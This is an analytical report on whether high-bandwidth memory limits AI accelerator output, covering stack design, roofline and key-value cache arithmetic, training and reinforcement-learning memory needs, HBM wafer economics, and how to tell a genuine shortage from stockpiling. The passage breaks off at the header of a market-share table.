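# Whether high-bandwidth memory limits AI compute, and how to tell a genuine shortage from stockpiling

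## High-bandwidth memory and how AI chips use it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory built as a stack of thin chips and placed right beside a processor, so that data moves between the two very fast. The chips are a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Ordinary servers and PCs use another form, DDR5, which is cheaper and denser but has much less bandwidth. The processors that train and run large AI models read enormous amounts of data from memory, and *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that all the leading ones use HBM. Such a processor, together with its memory, is usually called an accelerator. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are examples.

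Nearly all HBM comes from two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. The market roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron figures used in the research group Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. In October 2026 SK hynix described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

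SK hynix benefits when its customers believe this statement. The statement also does not establish whether memory limits AI compute (the installed capacity of accelerators to train and serve models), or whether the customers who have reserved the memory will use all of it.

### Dies, stacks and the base die

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit on each wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made* that a single copy, once cut out, is called a die. To make HBM, a manufacturer thins several DRAM dies (8 or 12 in most current products) and bonds them into a stack. Fine metal-filled holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and signals between layers. The holes take up area, so an HBM die is larger than an ordinary DRAM die that stores the same amount.

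The height of the stack is the number of DRAM dies in it, written as 8-high or 12-high. Adding more dies is hard, partly because the stack has to be as tall as the processor die next to it. Patel and colleagues report that the industry's limit was 720 microns until the standards body relaxed it to 775, the thickness of a standard wafer. Fitting more dies into that space requires thinner dies with smaller gaps between them, and thin dies warp and break.

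The DRAM dies sit on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. SK hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E but turned to TSMC for the next generation, HBM4, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, also fabricates most of the world's advanced processors. Samsung uses a 4-nanometre base die (Samsung, 2026). Part of the memory supply therefore now depends on a logic factory, and a shortage of base dies would delay SK hynix's HBM4 just as a shortage of DRAM would. This is probably a small risk for now, because TSMC planned to make HBM4 base dies on its N12 process, according to TrendForce, and N12 is several generations older than the processes used for the accelerators' own processors.

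### Capacity and bandwidth

Capacity is the amount of data that a memory can hold, here in gigabytes (GB). Bandwidth is the amount that can move in or out each second, in terabytes per second (TB/s), where a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes. For one stack:

- capacity = number of DRAM dies × gigabytes per die
- bandwidth = number of data connections × gigabits per second on each ÷ 8

The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. Stack height appears only in the first formula, so adding dies increases capacity but not bandwidth. An HBM3E die holds 3 GB, so an 8-high stack holds 24 GB and a 12-high stack holds 36 GB. Both have 1,024 data connections, and Siemens (2026) lists a bandwidth of just over 1.2 TB/s for HBM3E.

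JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. The standard allows stacks of 4 to 16 dies and doubles the number of data connections to 2,048, each running at up to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of about 2 TB/s. Manufacturers have since exceeded that speed. Micron's 12-high HBM4 runs at more than 2.8 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026), and Samsung advertises up to 3.3 TB/s.

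Dividing a stack's capacity by its bandwidth gives the time it takes to read the full stack once. The HBM4 rows below use 2.4 TB/s, the speed at which Nvidia's Rubin accelerator runs each of its stacks.

| Stack | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, 8-high | 24 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 20 milliseconds |
| HBM3E, 12-high | 36 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 30 milliseconds |
| HBM4, 12-high | 36 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 15 milliseconds |
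| HBM4, 16-high | 48 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 20 milliseconds |

According to Nvidia, memory capacity lets a large model fit on the chip along with the working data of many simultaneous users, and memory bandwidth keeps the processor supplied with data while the model writes its answer piece by piece.

Capacity and bandwidth can also change separately. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia lowered Rubin's published bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and left its capacity at 288 GB. The slower Rubin is a weaker product for some work, but it uses the same amount of DRAM. An estimate of how many accelerators the memory supply allows therefore has to start from gigabytes or stacks. Bandwidth is relevant later, when estimating what each accelerator can do.

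### The accelerator package and who makes it

An accelerator is a single package containing one or more logic dies, which do the calculations, and several HBM stacks. Rubin has two large compute dies and eight 36 GB stacks. At 12 DRAM dies per stack, each Rubin accelerator has 96 DRAM dies, plus eight base dies.

The logic dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer (usually silicon) with very dense wiring. An HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand separate wires to the processor, too many for a circuit board to carry in so small a space. Joining the parts this way is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Grunewald and Phenicie also describe EMIB, an alternative that does a similar job without the large interposer.

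The space along the edges of the logic die limits how much memory a package can hold. The memory stacks have to touch the die's edge, and Patel and colleagues point out that only two of the four edges are available, because the other two carry connections to the rest of the system. Designers therefore build memory upwards.

Few companies make or package these chips. TSMC fabricates the logic dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators and packages them with the memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Analysts often put TSMC's share of the world's advanced logic capacity at about 90%. The three HBM makers also produce more than 90% of all DRAM, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, so a company that wants to make more HBM quickly has to take most of the wafers from its ordinary memory production.

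Accelerators differ a good deal in how much memory they use. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists 432 GB of HBM4 for AMD's MI455X and 288 GB for Nvidia's Rubin. The memory in 300,000 Rubins would therefore fill only 200,000 MI455Xs, so the number of accelerators that a given memory supply allows depends on which accelerators are built.

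Published capacity can also understate how much memory went into a package. Nvidia's H100 has room for six stacks, but most versions shipped with five enabled. The eight-GPU version of Rubin may be a similar case. Its listed memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB in the September revision, which TechRadar says could reflect either smaller stacks or one disabled stack per GPU. Nvidia has not said which. If a stack is disabled, each GPU contains eight stacks from the world's supply, but only seven are usable.

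### From wafer to running workload

Between the memory factory and a working AI system, HBM passes through six stages:

1. Wafer: the memory maker fabricates DRAM dies, with their TSVs.
2. Stack: it bonds the dies onto a base die and tests the result.
3. Package: TSMC, in most cases, joins the stacks to logic dies. If this step fails, the stacks already attached are scrap.
4. Server: a manufacturer mounts the finished accelerators on boards and the boards in racks. Nvidia's main Rubin rack has 72 accelerators and 20.7 TB of HBM.
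5. Powered data centre: the rack goes into a building with enough electricity and cooling to switch it on.
6. Running workload: the accelerator trains a model or serves users.

Memory can wait between any two of these stages. A company that designs accelerators may buy HBM stacks before it has the logic dies to go with them. It records the stacks as raw materials, then as work in process during packaging, and as finished goods once the accelerator is complete but unsold. Some of this waiting is ordinary production time. Epoch AI assumes that HBM enters packaging about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships, with a plausible range of 8 to 16 weeks, so even an industry with no excess stock would have a couple of months' worth of memory in production.

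Other stocks are far larger than production time can explain. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025. At 141 GB each, they held nearly 99 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for some 340,000 of the newer B300s, when HBM was very scarce. Nvidia was probably waiting for export licences to sell them to Chinese customers, so even a stock this large is not proof of hoarding.

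The last two stages can also delay the use of a lot of memory. According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin accelerators. These contain 320,000 HBM stacks, or close to 4 million DRAM dies, which all sit idle if the grid connection is late. A memory maker would have recorded the stacks as sold many months earlier.

### Shortage, stockpiling, reservation and consumption

Consumption means memory built into accelerators that are installed and running, which is the sixth stage. Epoch AI counts memory as consumed earlier, when the stacks enter packaging, so its figures include memory in accelerators that are still in a warehouse. This is sensible for measuring pressure on factories, but it can't show whether the memory is in use.

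A reservation is a claim on future output, such as an order, a contract or a deposit, made before the supplier has delivered anything. SK hynix's phrase "effectively sold out" covers more than reservations. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the company combined the volumes in signed long-term agreements with those still "under discussion" with customers. The company said the volumes under discussion were very likely to become orders, and they may, but neither side had committed to them. The signed agreements covered more than half of the company's total production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

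A genuine shortage exists when buyers would buy more memory at current prices and use it promptly, but cannot get it. By this definition, a buyer who wants memory for a data centre that opens in two years does not face a shortage today, and neither does a buyer who would want it only at half the price.

Precautionary stockpiling means buying or reserving more memory than planned production will use in a given period, to insure against later scarcity. This is legitimate, and a company with billions of dollars in half-finished data centres has good reason to hold spare memory.

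A market can have a genuine shortage and hoarding at the same time, so evidence of hoarding doesn't count against a shortage. Suppose that makers can supply 100 units of HBM in a year, and that buyers could use 130 but order 200. The shortage is 30 units, because the work that needs them will go undone. Order inflation is 70 units, the amount by which orders exceed what buyers would use if supply were plentiful.

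Now take away the figure of 130, which no supplier or customer publishes. What remains is that orders are twice supply, and that fits very different worlds:

| Supply | Orders | Real need | Shortage | Order inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 90 | 0 | 110 |
| 100 | 200 | 130 | 30 | 70 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

In the first row, buyers fear a shortage but there is none. In the last, every order is genuine and half of the useful work is not getting done. *SK하이닉스 "HBM 적층 단수 하향, 주문이 공급 2배 상회 영향"* (이, 2026) reports SK hynix's statement that customers' requests exceed twice what it can supply. That statement may be accurate and still not show which row the market is in.

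Physical stockpiling can worsen the shortage that prompted it. It does more harm than inflated orders, which use up no supply until someone fills them. If 10 of the 100 units in the middle row go into a warehouse as a reserve, only 90 reach working machines, and the unmet need grows from 30 to 40.

Whether memory limits accelerator output and how much of the order book reflects real need are separate questions. HBM is the binding constraint if a little more of it would yield more accelerators while the supply of logic dies and packaging stayed the same. The amount of real need in the order book is the number missing from the middle of the table. Memory could limit output even if a third of orders were placed as insurance, and every order could reflect real need in a year when packaging was the limit.

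## Working out when memory limits training and serving

A running accelerator moves data from its HBM stacks to its logic dies and does arithmetic on that data, mostly at the same time. Whichever job takes longer sets the speed. Engineers find out which one it is with the roofline model, which *RooflineBench* (2026) gives in its standard form:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, bandwidth × operations per byte)

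Operations per byte is the number of additions and multiplications a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, so it depends on the program as well as the chip. The two limits are equal when this number equals the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. A program below this crossover is bandwidth-bound, so faster logic would not speed it up. Programs above it are compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

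An accelerator can be bandwidth-bound even in a year when HBM is plentiful.

### The crossover for Nvidia's Rubin

Nvidia lists a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s for Rubin (the lowered figure of September 2026). It also lists several arithmetic rates, because the chip works faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. The advertised 50 PFLOPS, or 50 million billion operations per second, is a "sparse" rate, which assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The dense rates below assume no skipping.

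| Number format | Bytes per number | Dense arithmetic rate | Crossover (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 4 PFLOPS | 208 |
| FP8 | 1 | 17.5 PFLOPS | 911 |
| NVFP4 | 0.5 | 35 PFLOPS | 1,823 |

Using the sparse figure would put the NVFP4 crossover at about 2,600 and exaggerate how often bandwidth limits the chip.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami et al., 2024) reports that over 20 years, peak arithmetic grew 60,000-fold while DRAM bandwidth grew 100-fold. Between recent chips, the change depends on numerical precision. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) gives a crossover of about 206 for Nvidia's older H200, which corresponds to 16-bit arithmetic, and Rubin's 16-bit crossover is almost the same. The gap has widened because models now run in 8 or 4 bits, where Rubin's arithmetic is much faster.

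### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To serve a request, the model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill). It then writes its answer one token at a time (decode), because each token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often compute-bound and decode as memory-bound.

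Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which fits on one Rubin, shows why. It has about 70 billion parameters (also called weights), the model's learned numbers. At one byte each, they fill 70 GB. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or about 140 billion operations.

Suppose a user sends an 8,000-token prompt. The arithmetic takes at least 64 milliseconds at the FP8 rate, not counting a small amount for attention. Reading the weights from memory takes 3.6 milliseconds, and one read can serve all 8,000 tokens. Prefill is therefore compute-bound by a wide margin.

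To write the first token of the answer, the chip has to read the same 70 GB again, which takes 3.6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.008 milliseconds. The program performs two operations per byte, and the chip's crossover is 911 operations per byte, so the program uses about 0.2% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. At best it writes around 270 tokens per second.

Operators get around this by batching, which means decoding many users' requests together. One reading of the weights then produces one token for each request, and operations per byte rise in proportion to the number of requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for Epoch AI, derives the batch size at which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic:

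crossover batch = bytes per parameter × arithmetic rate ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

For Rubin this comes to 456 requests in FP8 and the same in NVFP4, because halving the size of each number doubles the arithmetic rate and halves the data to read.

Many large models need a bigger batch than this because they are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, or experts. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, so each expert processes a sixteenth of the batch on average. The batch therefore needs about 7,300 requests for an average expert to reach the crossover, though operators can spread those requests over many chips.

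### The key-value cache

The crossover formula counts only the weights, and decode has to read something else as well. To choose the next token, a model compares it with every earlier token in the conversation, a step called attention. Recomputing the earlier tokens each time would be wasteful, so the serving software stores two lists of numbers for each of them, a key and a value, in HBM. Pandey, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference*, give the size of this key-value cache:

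cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so at one byte per number each token takes up 164 kilobytes of cache. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up 1.3 GB. Requests in a batch all use the same weights, but each usually needs its own cache.

Capacity then limits the batch:

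largest batch = (usable memory − weights − reserved memory) ÷ (cache bytes per token × average tokens per request)

Pandey and colleagues compared their predictions of cache capacity with the capacity that vLLM, a widely used serving program, reported at start-up. The average error was 3.5% over 11 set-ups on Nvidia's H100 and 5% over 12 on the newer GB300, so this part of the calculation is dependable.

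If the software can use 90% of a Rubin's 288 GB of memory, it has 259 GB, not accounting for its small reserved buffers. The weights leave 189 GB of that for the cache, which is enough for 144 requests of 8,000 tokens each. The table shows what the roofline allows.

| Requests in batch | Data read per step | Time to read it | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
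|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 3.7 ms | 0.01 ms | 270 | 270 |
| 32 | 112 GB | 5.8 ms | 0.3 ms | 5,500 | 170 |
| 144 | 259 GB | 13.5 ms | 1.3 ms | 10,700 | 74 |

Batching raises total output about fortyfold, but the work is still limited by memory bandwidth. Even with the memory full, the arithmetic takes a tenth as long as reading from memory. The chip runs out of memory at 144 requests, far short of the 456 at which the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights alone.

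More memory capacity would not change this, because each added request brings another 1.3 GB to read. For this model on this chip, once requests average more than about 950 tokens, no batch is large enough to make decode compute-bound. Erdil likewise concludes that, at long contexts, models with the usual kinds of attention are bandwidth-bound at any batch size. The main exceptions are models that compress the cache heavily, such as DeepSeek-V3, which Erdil expects to become compute-bound at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

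Long conversations are expensive for the same reason. In the example, only 18 requests of 64,000 tokens each fit in memory, and total output falls to about 1,300 tokens per second. Erdil calculates the cost for Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, at a context of 100,000 tokens. Each new token requires reading 36 GB of cache, which alone costs about $6 per million tokens on H100s rented at $2 an hour.

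Ma and Patterson list trends in model design that strain both memory capacity and bandwidth: mixture-of-experts models, long chains of reasoning, images and video, long contexts and document retrieval. Diffusion, a method that generates all the tokens together and then refines them, is the only trend on their list that mainly needs more arithmetic.

### How much capacity matters

Capacity and bandwidth affect output differently, which matters when HBM is scarce and a designer has to choose between them. In the example with 8,000-token requests, doubling Rubin's bandwidth would double output, while doubling its capacity would add only 18%, because most of the data read at each step is already cache. Halving the capacity would cut output by 37%, because the weights would then fill more than half of the usable memory.

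Researchers disagree about how often capacity is the limit. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, call it the first challenge. In their model, a 405-billion-parameter Llama needs a 15.75 GB cache for a single user with a 64,000-token context. Serving 32 such users takes 881 GB including the weights, or at least four Rubin GPUs. Erdil argues that capacity rarely constrains an efficient set-up on Nvidia's chips. Reading all 80 GB of an H100's memory takes 24 milliseconds, so an operator who promises each user more than about 41 tokens per second could not use a larger memory.

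For Rubin, the same calculation gives 15 milliseconds per step, or 67 tokens per second. At a promised 100 tokens per second, the chip in this example could read only 192 GB per step, so a third of its memory would be of no use.

I think these positions are compatible. Davies and colleagues calculate the least memory that can serve a model at all, while Erdil assumes the operator has already bought enough chips to serve it fast, and the memory comes with the chips. Erdil's argument is weaker where memory holds data that the chip does not read at every step, such as the caches of users who have paused. Erdil probably also understates the value of memory capacity for slow, cheap work with no user waiting.

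Too little memory per chip also forces an operator to spread a model over more chips. *FLINT* (2026) compares the smallest system that can hold a model with a hypothetical one that fits everything in a single package. The multi-chip system spends time on communication, synchronisation and waiting for the chips with the busiest experts.

### What measurements show

In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) used hardware counters to measure activity inside H100s during decode. They ran small models, including Mistral-7B. As they raised the batch from 4 requests to 258, the attention step's use of the available bandwidth rose from 28% to 92%, while its operations per byte stayed just under 4. Erdil's theory predicts 4 for Mistral-7B, in which four attention heads share each cached key and value and every number takes two bytes. Across the whole decode phase, the matrix arithmetic units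 were active less than 30% of the time on average.

These H100s had 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, about half as much as the standard version, so they would have reached the bandwidth limit early. The figure for operations per byte is more important, and it does not depend on the chip's bandwidth. The tests also support Erdil's view on capacity, at least for small models. Output levelled off well before the memory was full, and for some of the models tested, the operator could have freed up to 55 GB with little loss.

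The simple roofline is much less reliable for predicting actual speeds. Pandey and colleagues, two of whom work at Nvidia, timed decode steps and found that the roofline's predictions were off by an average of 40% on the H100 and 56% on the GB300. At small batches, much of each step's time goes to fixed overhead, such as starting each small program on the chip, which doesn't depend on bandwidth or arithmetic. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) likewise found that, with a batch of one, the H100 used a smaller share of its peak bandwidth than any other GPU tested. Actual speeds will therefore be lower than those in the table above.

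The network between chips also weakens the link between bandwidth and speed. Erdil estimates that for short contexts, doubling memory bandwidth alone shortens the time per token by about 20% or less, because the chips sharing a model spend so long exchanging results. In simulations by Davies and colleagues, going from 8 chips to 128 raised the large Llama's speed for a single user from 86 to 776 tokens per second, a ninefold gain from sixteen times the chips. When they compared chips with the same arithmetic rate but different memory, more than quadrupling the bandwidth, from 4 to 18 TB/s, roughly doubled the speed each user could get. Davies and colleagues work at Nvidia, which sells expensive memory as part of its products, but the benefit they report from faster memory is, if anything, modest.

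Serving also includes prefill. Pandey and colleagues divided an eight-GPU server between prefill and decode and measured which split served the most requests. With a small Llama model, prompts of about 1,000 tokens and answers of about 2,000, the best split was one GPU for prefill and seven for decode. With prompts of about 33,000 tokens and answers of 256, it was six for prefill and two for decode. A service that reads long documents and writes short summaries may therefore spend most of its accelerator time on prefill, which is compute-bound.

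Erdil estimates that running a 70-billion-parameter Llama on H100s uses about 17% of the available arithmetic capacity during decode and probably 50% or more during prefill. On these figures, an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token, which is close to the ratio between the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4o.

### Training

Training resembles prefill. The tokens are already known, so the model processes whole texts at once, and each reading of the weights serves thousands of tokens. In a single step, for example, the chip might multiply an 8,192-by-8,192 grid of weights by the data for 8,192 tokens. With one-byte numbers, that takes about 5,500 operations per byte, including the data the chip reads and writes for the tokens. This is six times Rubin's FP8 crossover.

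*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) models training for a 110-billion-parameter network split across four chips. Raising the batch on each chip from 1 to 32 made each step take 32 times as long, so the amount of training per second did not change. The arithmetic units were already fully occupied at a batch of one, so extra memory bandwidth would have done little to speed up training.

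In training, memory capacity matters more than bandwidth. Besides the weights, the chips have to hold gradients (the corrections computed at each step), the optimizer's running averages of past corrections, and intermediate results. A common recipe takes 16 bytes per parameter, not counting intermediate results. At that rate, a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 6.5 TB, which takes at least 23 Rubin chips or 81 H100s with 80 GB each.

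A large training run rarely lacks memory in total, because it already uses thousands of accelerators for their arithmetic. The memory capacity of each chip determines how many chips must share each copy of the model, and therefore how much they must communicate. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, identifies memory capacity as one of three obstacles to training mixture-of-experts models, along with communication and the inefficiency of many small calculations. One of its remedies is to discard some intermediate results and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them adds roughly a third to the arithmetic. A chip with too little memory can therefore still train the model, but part of its arithmetic repeats earlier work.

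### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models better at reasoning and at working as agents, combines training and serving. The model generates several answers to each problem through ordinary decode, a program or another model scores them, and an update then makes the better answers more likely.

Generating answers also takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured it at nearly 70% of the total on average, and *NgramRL* (2026) reports that it can exceed 70% of a training step. This is partly because answers differ in length. When most of a batch has finished, a few long answers are still running, and the chip again reads all the weights for a handful of tokens. Where the same chips handle both generation and training, memory capacity is also tight, because the key-value cache has to fit alongside the gradients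 and the optimizer's data.

*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) calculates how much faster decoding can help from the share of the training step spent generating text, since only that share gets shorter. The same calculation works for hardware upgrades. If generation takes 70% of a step and is entirely bandwidth-bound, doubling the bandwidth cuts the step to 65% of its former length. Doubling the arithmetic rate shortens only the other 30% and leaves the step at 85%. Real gains from bandwidth would be smaller because some generation time goes to prefill and fixed overhead. Still, training depends more on memory bandwidth as developers shift more of it from reading text to generating it.

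### Counting AI compute

Analysts often measure AI compute by multiplying the number of accelerators by their arithmetic rate. This method counts Nvidia's H100 and H200 as equal because their arithmetic rates are the same, but the H100 has 80 GB of memory at 3.3 TB/s and the H200 has 141 GB at 4.8 TB/s. Under the assumptions used above, and ignoring network overhead, eight H200s serving Llama 3.1 70B can generate about 1.5 times as many tokens per second as eight H100s. Counting the two chips as equal is reasonable for large-batch training, where they perform nearly the same, but not for decode.

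A fairer count needs an estimate of the work. Let *f* be the share of time that a reference chip spends on bandwidth-bound work. Another chip's value relative to it is then roughly

relative value = 1 ÷ (*f* ÷ bandwidth ratio + (1 − *f*) ÷ arithmetic ratio)

The two versions of Rubin make a useful test because the GPU on the eight-GPU board has 93% of the arithmetic throughput of the one in the 72-GPU rack but only 85% of the memory bandwidth. Dividing the board totals that TechRadar reports by eight gives about 16.25 TB/s of bandwidth, 250 GB of memory and 16.25 PFLOPS of dense FP8 compute per GPU.

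| Use | Share of time bandwidth-bound | 100,000 GPUs on eight-GPU boards equal |
|---|---|---|
| Large-batch training | 0% | 93,000 rack Rubins |
| Reinforcement learning | 70% | 87,000 |
| Decode, same batch | 100% | 85,000 |
| Decode, memory full | 100% | 80,000 |

The last row is lower because the smaller memory also holds fewer requests (118 instead of 144 in the Llama example). The choice of workload changes the count by 13,000 accelerators, even though every row describes the same chips.

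## Estimating how much high-bandwidth memory can be made

Four numbers determine how much HBM a maker produces:

stacks per month = wafers per month × good dies per wafer × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack

Good dies are those that pass testing before assembly. The stacking yield is the share of them that end up in a working stack. Each die in current products holds 3 GB, so total capacity in gigabytes is the number of stacks times the number of dies per stack times 3. Outsiders have to estimate most of these numbers, and their estimates vary a lot.

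### Putting numbers into the formula

Published figures for HBM capacity at the end of 2026 add up to about 580,000 wafers a month. Samsung accounts for 250,000 (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand*). The bank UBS estimates 230,000 for SK hynix (The Korea Herald, *Samsung poised to overtake SK hynix in HBM race*). An industry source expects Micron to have about 100,000 (권, 2026, *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다*).

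Actual use is probably lower. The market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) that HBM will take 22% of the three makers' DRAM wafers by the end of the year. SK hynix starts about 550,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to Tech Times' *SK hynix DRAM Capacity Roadmap Revealed* (2026), and earned 25 to 29% of the industry's DRAM revenue in early 2026. If its share of wafers is similar, the three makers together start 1.7 to 2 million wafers a month, of which about 400,000 would be for HBM.

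The number of good dies per wafer depends on die size and yield. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 530 dies, assuming each is 120 square millimetres. SamMobile (2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that Samsung's HBM4 yield has reached 80%, and Financial News' *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (2026) puts the yield of the next generation, HBM4E, above 70%. If these yields refer to single dies, a wafer produces about 420 good dies at 80% and 370 at 70%. A more pessimistic yield of 60% would give 320.

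Stacking losses grow with height, because one failed bond can ruin the whole stack. If each bond succeeds 98.5% of the time, 83% of 12-high stacks work (0.985 to the twelfth power). At 98% per bond the figure is 78%, and at 99% it is 89%.

A middle case of 490,000 wafers a month, 370 good dies per wafer, 83% stacking yield and 12 dies per stack gives 12.5 million stacks a month. The other rows change one input at a time.

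| Input changed | Range | Stacks per month | Gigabytes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (middle case) | | 12.5 million | 451 million |
| Wafers | 400,000 to 580,000 | 10.2 to 14.8 million | 369 to 534 million |
| Good dies per wafer | 320 to 420 | 10.8 to 14.2 million | 390 to 512 million |
| Stacking yield | 78% to 89% | 11.8 to 13.4 million | 424 to 484 million |
| Dies per stack | 16 to 8 | 8.9 to 20.1 million | 427 to 482 million |

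Stack height mainly affects the number of stacks and barely changes the number of gigabytes. According to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026), the two companies plan to ship 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia from the second quarter of 2027. Stack shipments could therefore jump that year with little increase in total gigabytes. The number of wafers is the most important input for estimating gigabytes, and also one of the least certain.

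Shipment forecasts provide a check. ZDNet Korea's *삼성·SK HBM, 올해도 잘 팔린다...양사 도합 300억Gb 달할 듯* forecasts that Samsung will ship about 11 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026 and SK hynix about 20 billion. (Eight gigabits make a gigabyte.) Converting these totals to dies and dividing by the reported number of wafers gives 300 to 420 finished dies per wafer for SK hynix, depending on how fast its capacity grew during the year. The figure for Samsung is only 150 to 225.

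Multiplying Samsung's reported wafer capacity by its reported yield gives about twice its expected shipments. Samsung probably doesn't use all the capacity that press reports credit it with, or its yields were far below 80% for much of the year. Some wafers started in late 2026 also won't ship until 2027.

### Why HBM takes three times the wafer capacity of DDR5

Micron said in 2024 that a bit of HBM3E needs about three times as much wafer as a bit of DDR5, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates three to four times as much.

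Several losses multiply to produce this ratio. An HBM die is larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity, so fewer fit on a wafer. Making it takes nearly 20 more steps, according to Tech Times, including etching the TSVs and thinning the wafer, and each step can ruin some dies. Stacking then wastes some of the good ones. For example, if an HBM die were twice as large and its overall yield were two thirds that of DDR5, the ratio would be three. If its yield were half that of DDR5, the ratio would be four.

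TrendForce's estimates imply a similar figure. It expects HBM to take 22% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but provide only 9% of DRAM bits, so an average wafer of other DRAM would yield about 2.9 times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. In the middle case above, 10,000 wafers a month make about 9 million gigabytes of HBM, but would make roughly 28 million gigabytes of DDR5.

Jishnu and Ansari (2026) write in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same production lines. This is true of the early steps, which form the memory cells. But Tech Times notes that the equipment for TSVs and stacking has no use in ordinary DRAM without extensive changes. A maker can therefore switch wafers from HBM to DDR5 fairly easily, though it needs extra equipment to switch the other way.

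TrendForce found that SK hynix moved some capacity to DDR5 and low-power DRAM in 2026 after customer approval of its HBM4 slipped, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). HBM output can therefore fall short of HBM capacity.

### Whether DDR5 is now as profitable

According to TrendForce, 64 GB DDR5 server modules became more profitable than HBM in the first quarter of 2026 and brought in more revenue per wafer. HBM makers had fixed their prices for the year, while DDR5 prices kept rising every quarter.

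At a wafer ratio of three, HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabit as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer. TrendForce puts the average HBM price at $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 and $3.70 in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). The 64 GB DDR5 module earns more per wafer than HBM if it sells for more than about $285 at the 2026 HBM price, or $630 at the 2027 price. At a ratio of four, those thresholds fall to about $214 and $474.

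DDR5 may continue to earn more than HBM in 2027. IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* reproduces TrendForce's quarterly forecasts, which add up to a rise of 8 to 31% in ordinary DRAM prices between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. HBM's price more than doubles, which at least narrows the gap, but whether it closes the gap depends on how far the DDR5 module's price has already risen above $285.

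TrendForce expected makers to divide their wafers according to the outcome of the HBM price talks. SK hynix and Samsung have since settled their 2027 HBM volumes, so a large switch back to DDR5 next year is unlikely. The incentive to switch matters more for 2028, when makers will again choose how to use their new wafers.

### Who makes HBM, and what share of DRAM it takes

Samsung is catching up with SK hynix. The table gives estimates and forecasts by the research firm Counterpoint, as reported by Tech Times, Silicon Almanac and 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*.

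| Maker | Revenue share, Q1 2026 | Revenue share, Q2 2026 | Shipment share, 2026 | Shipment share, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
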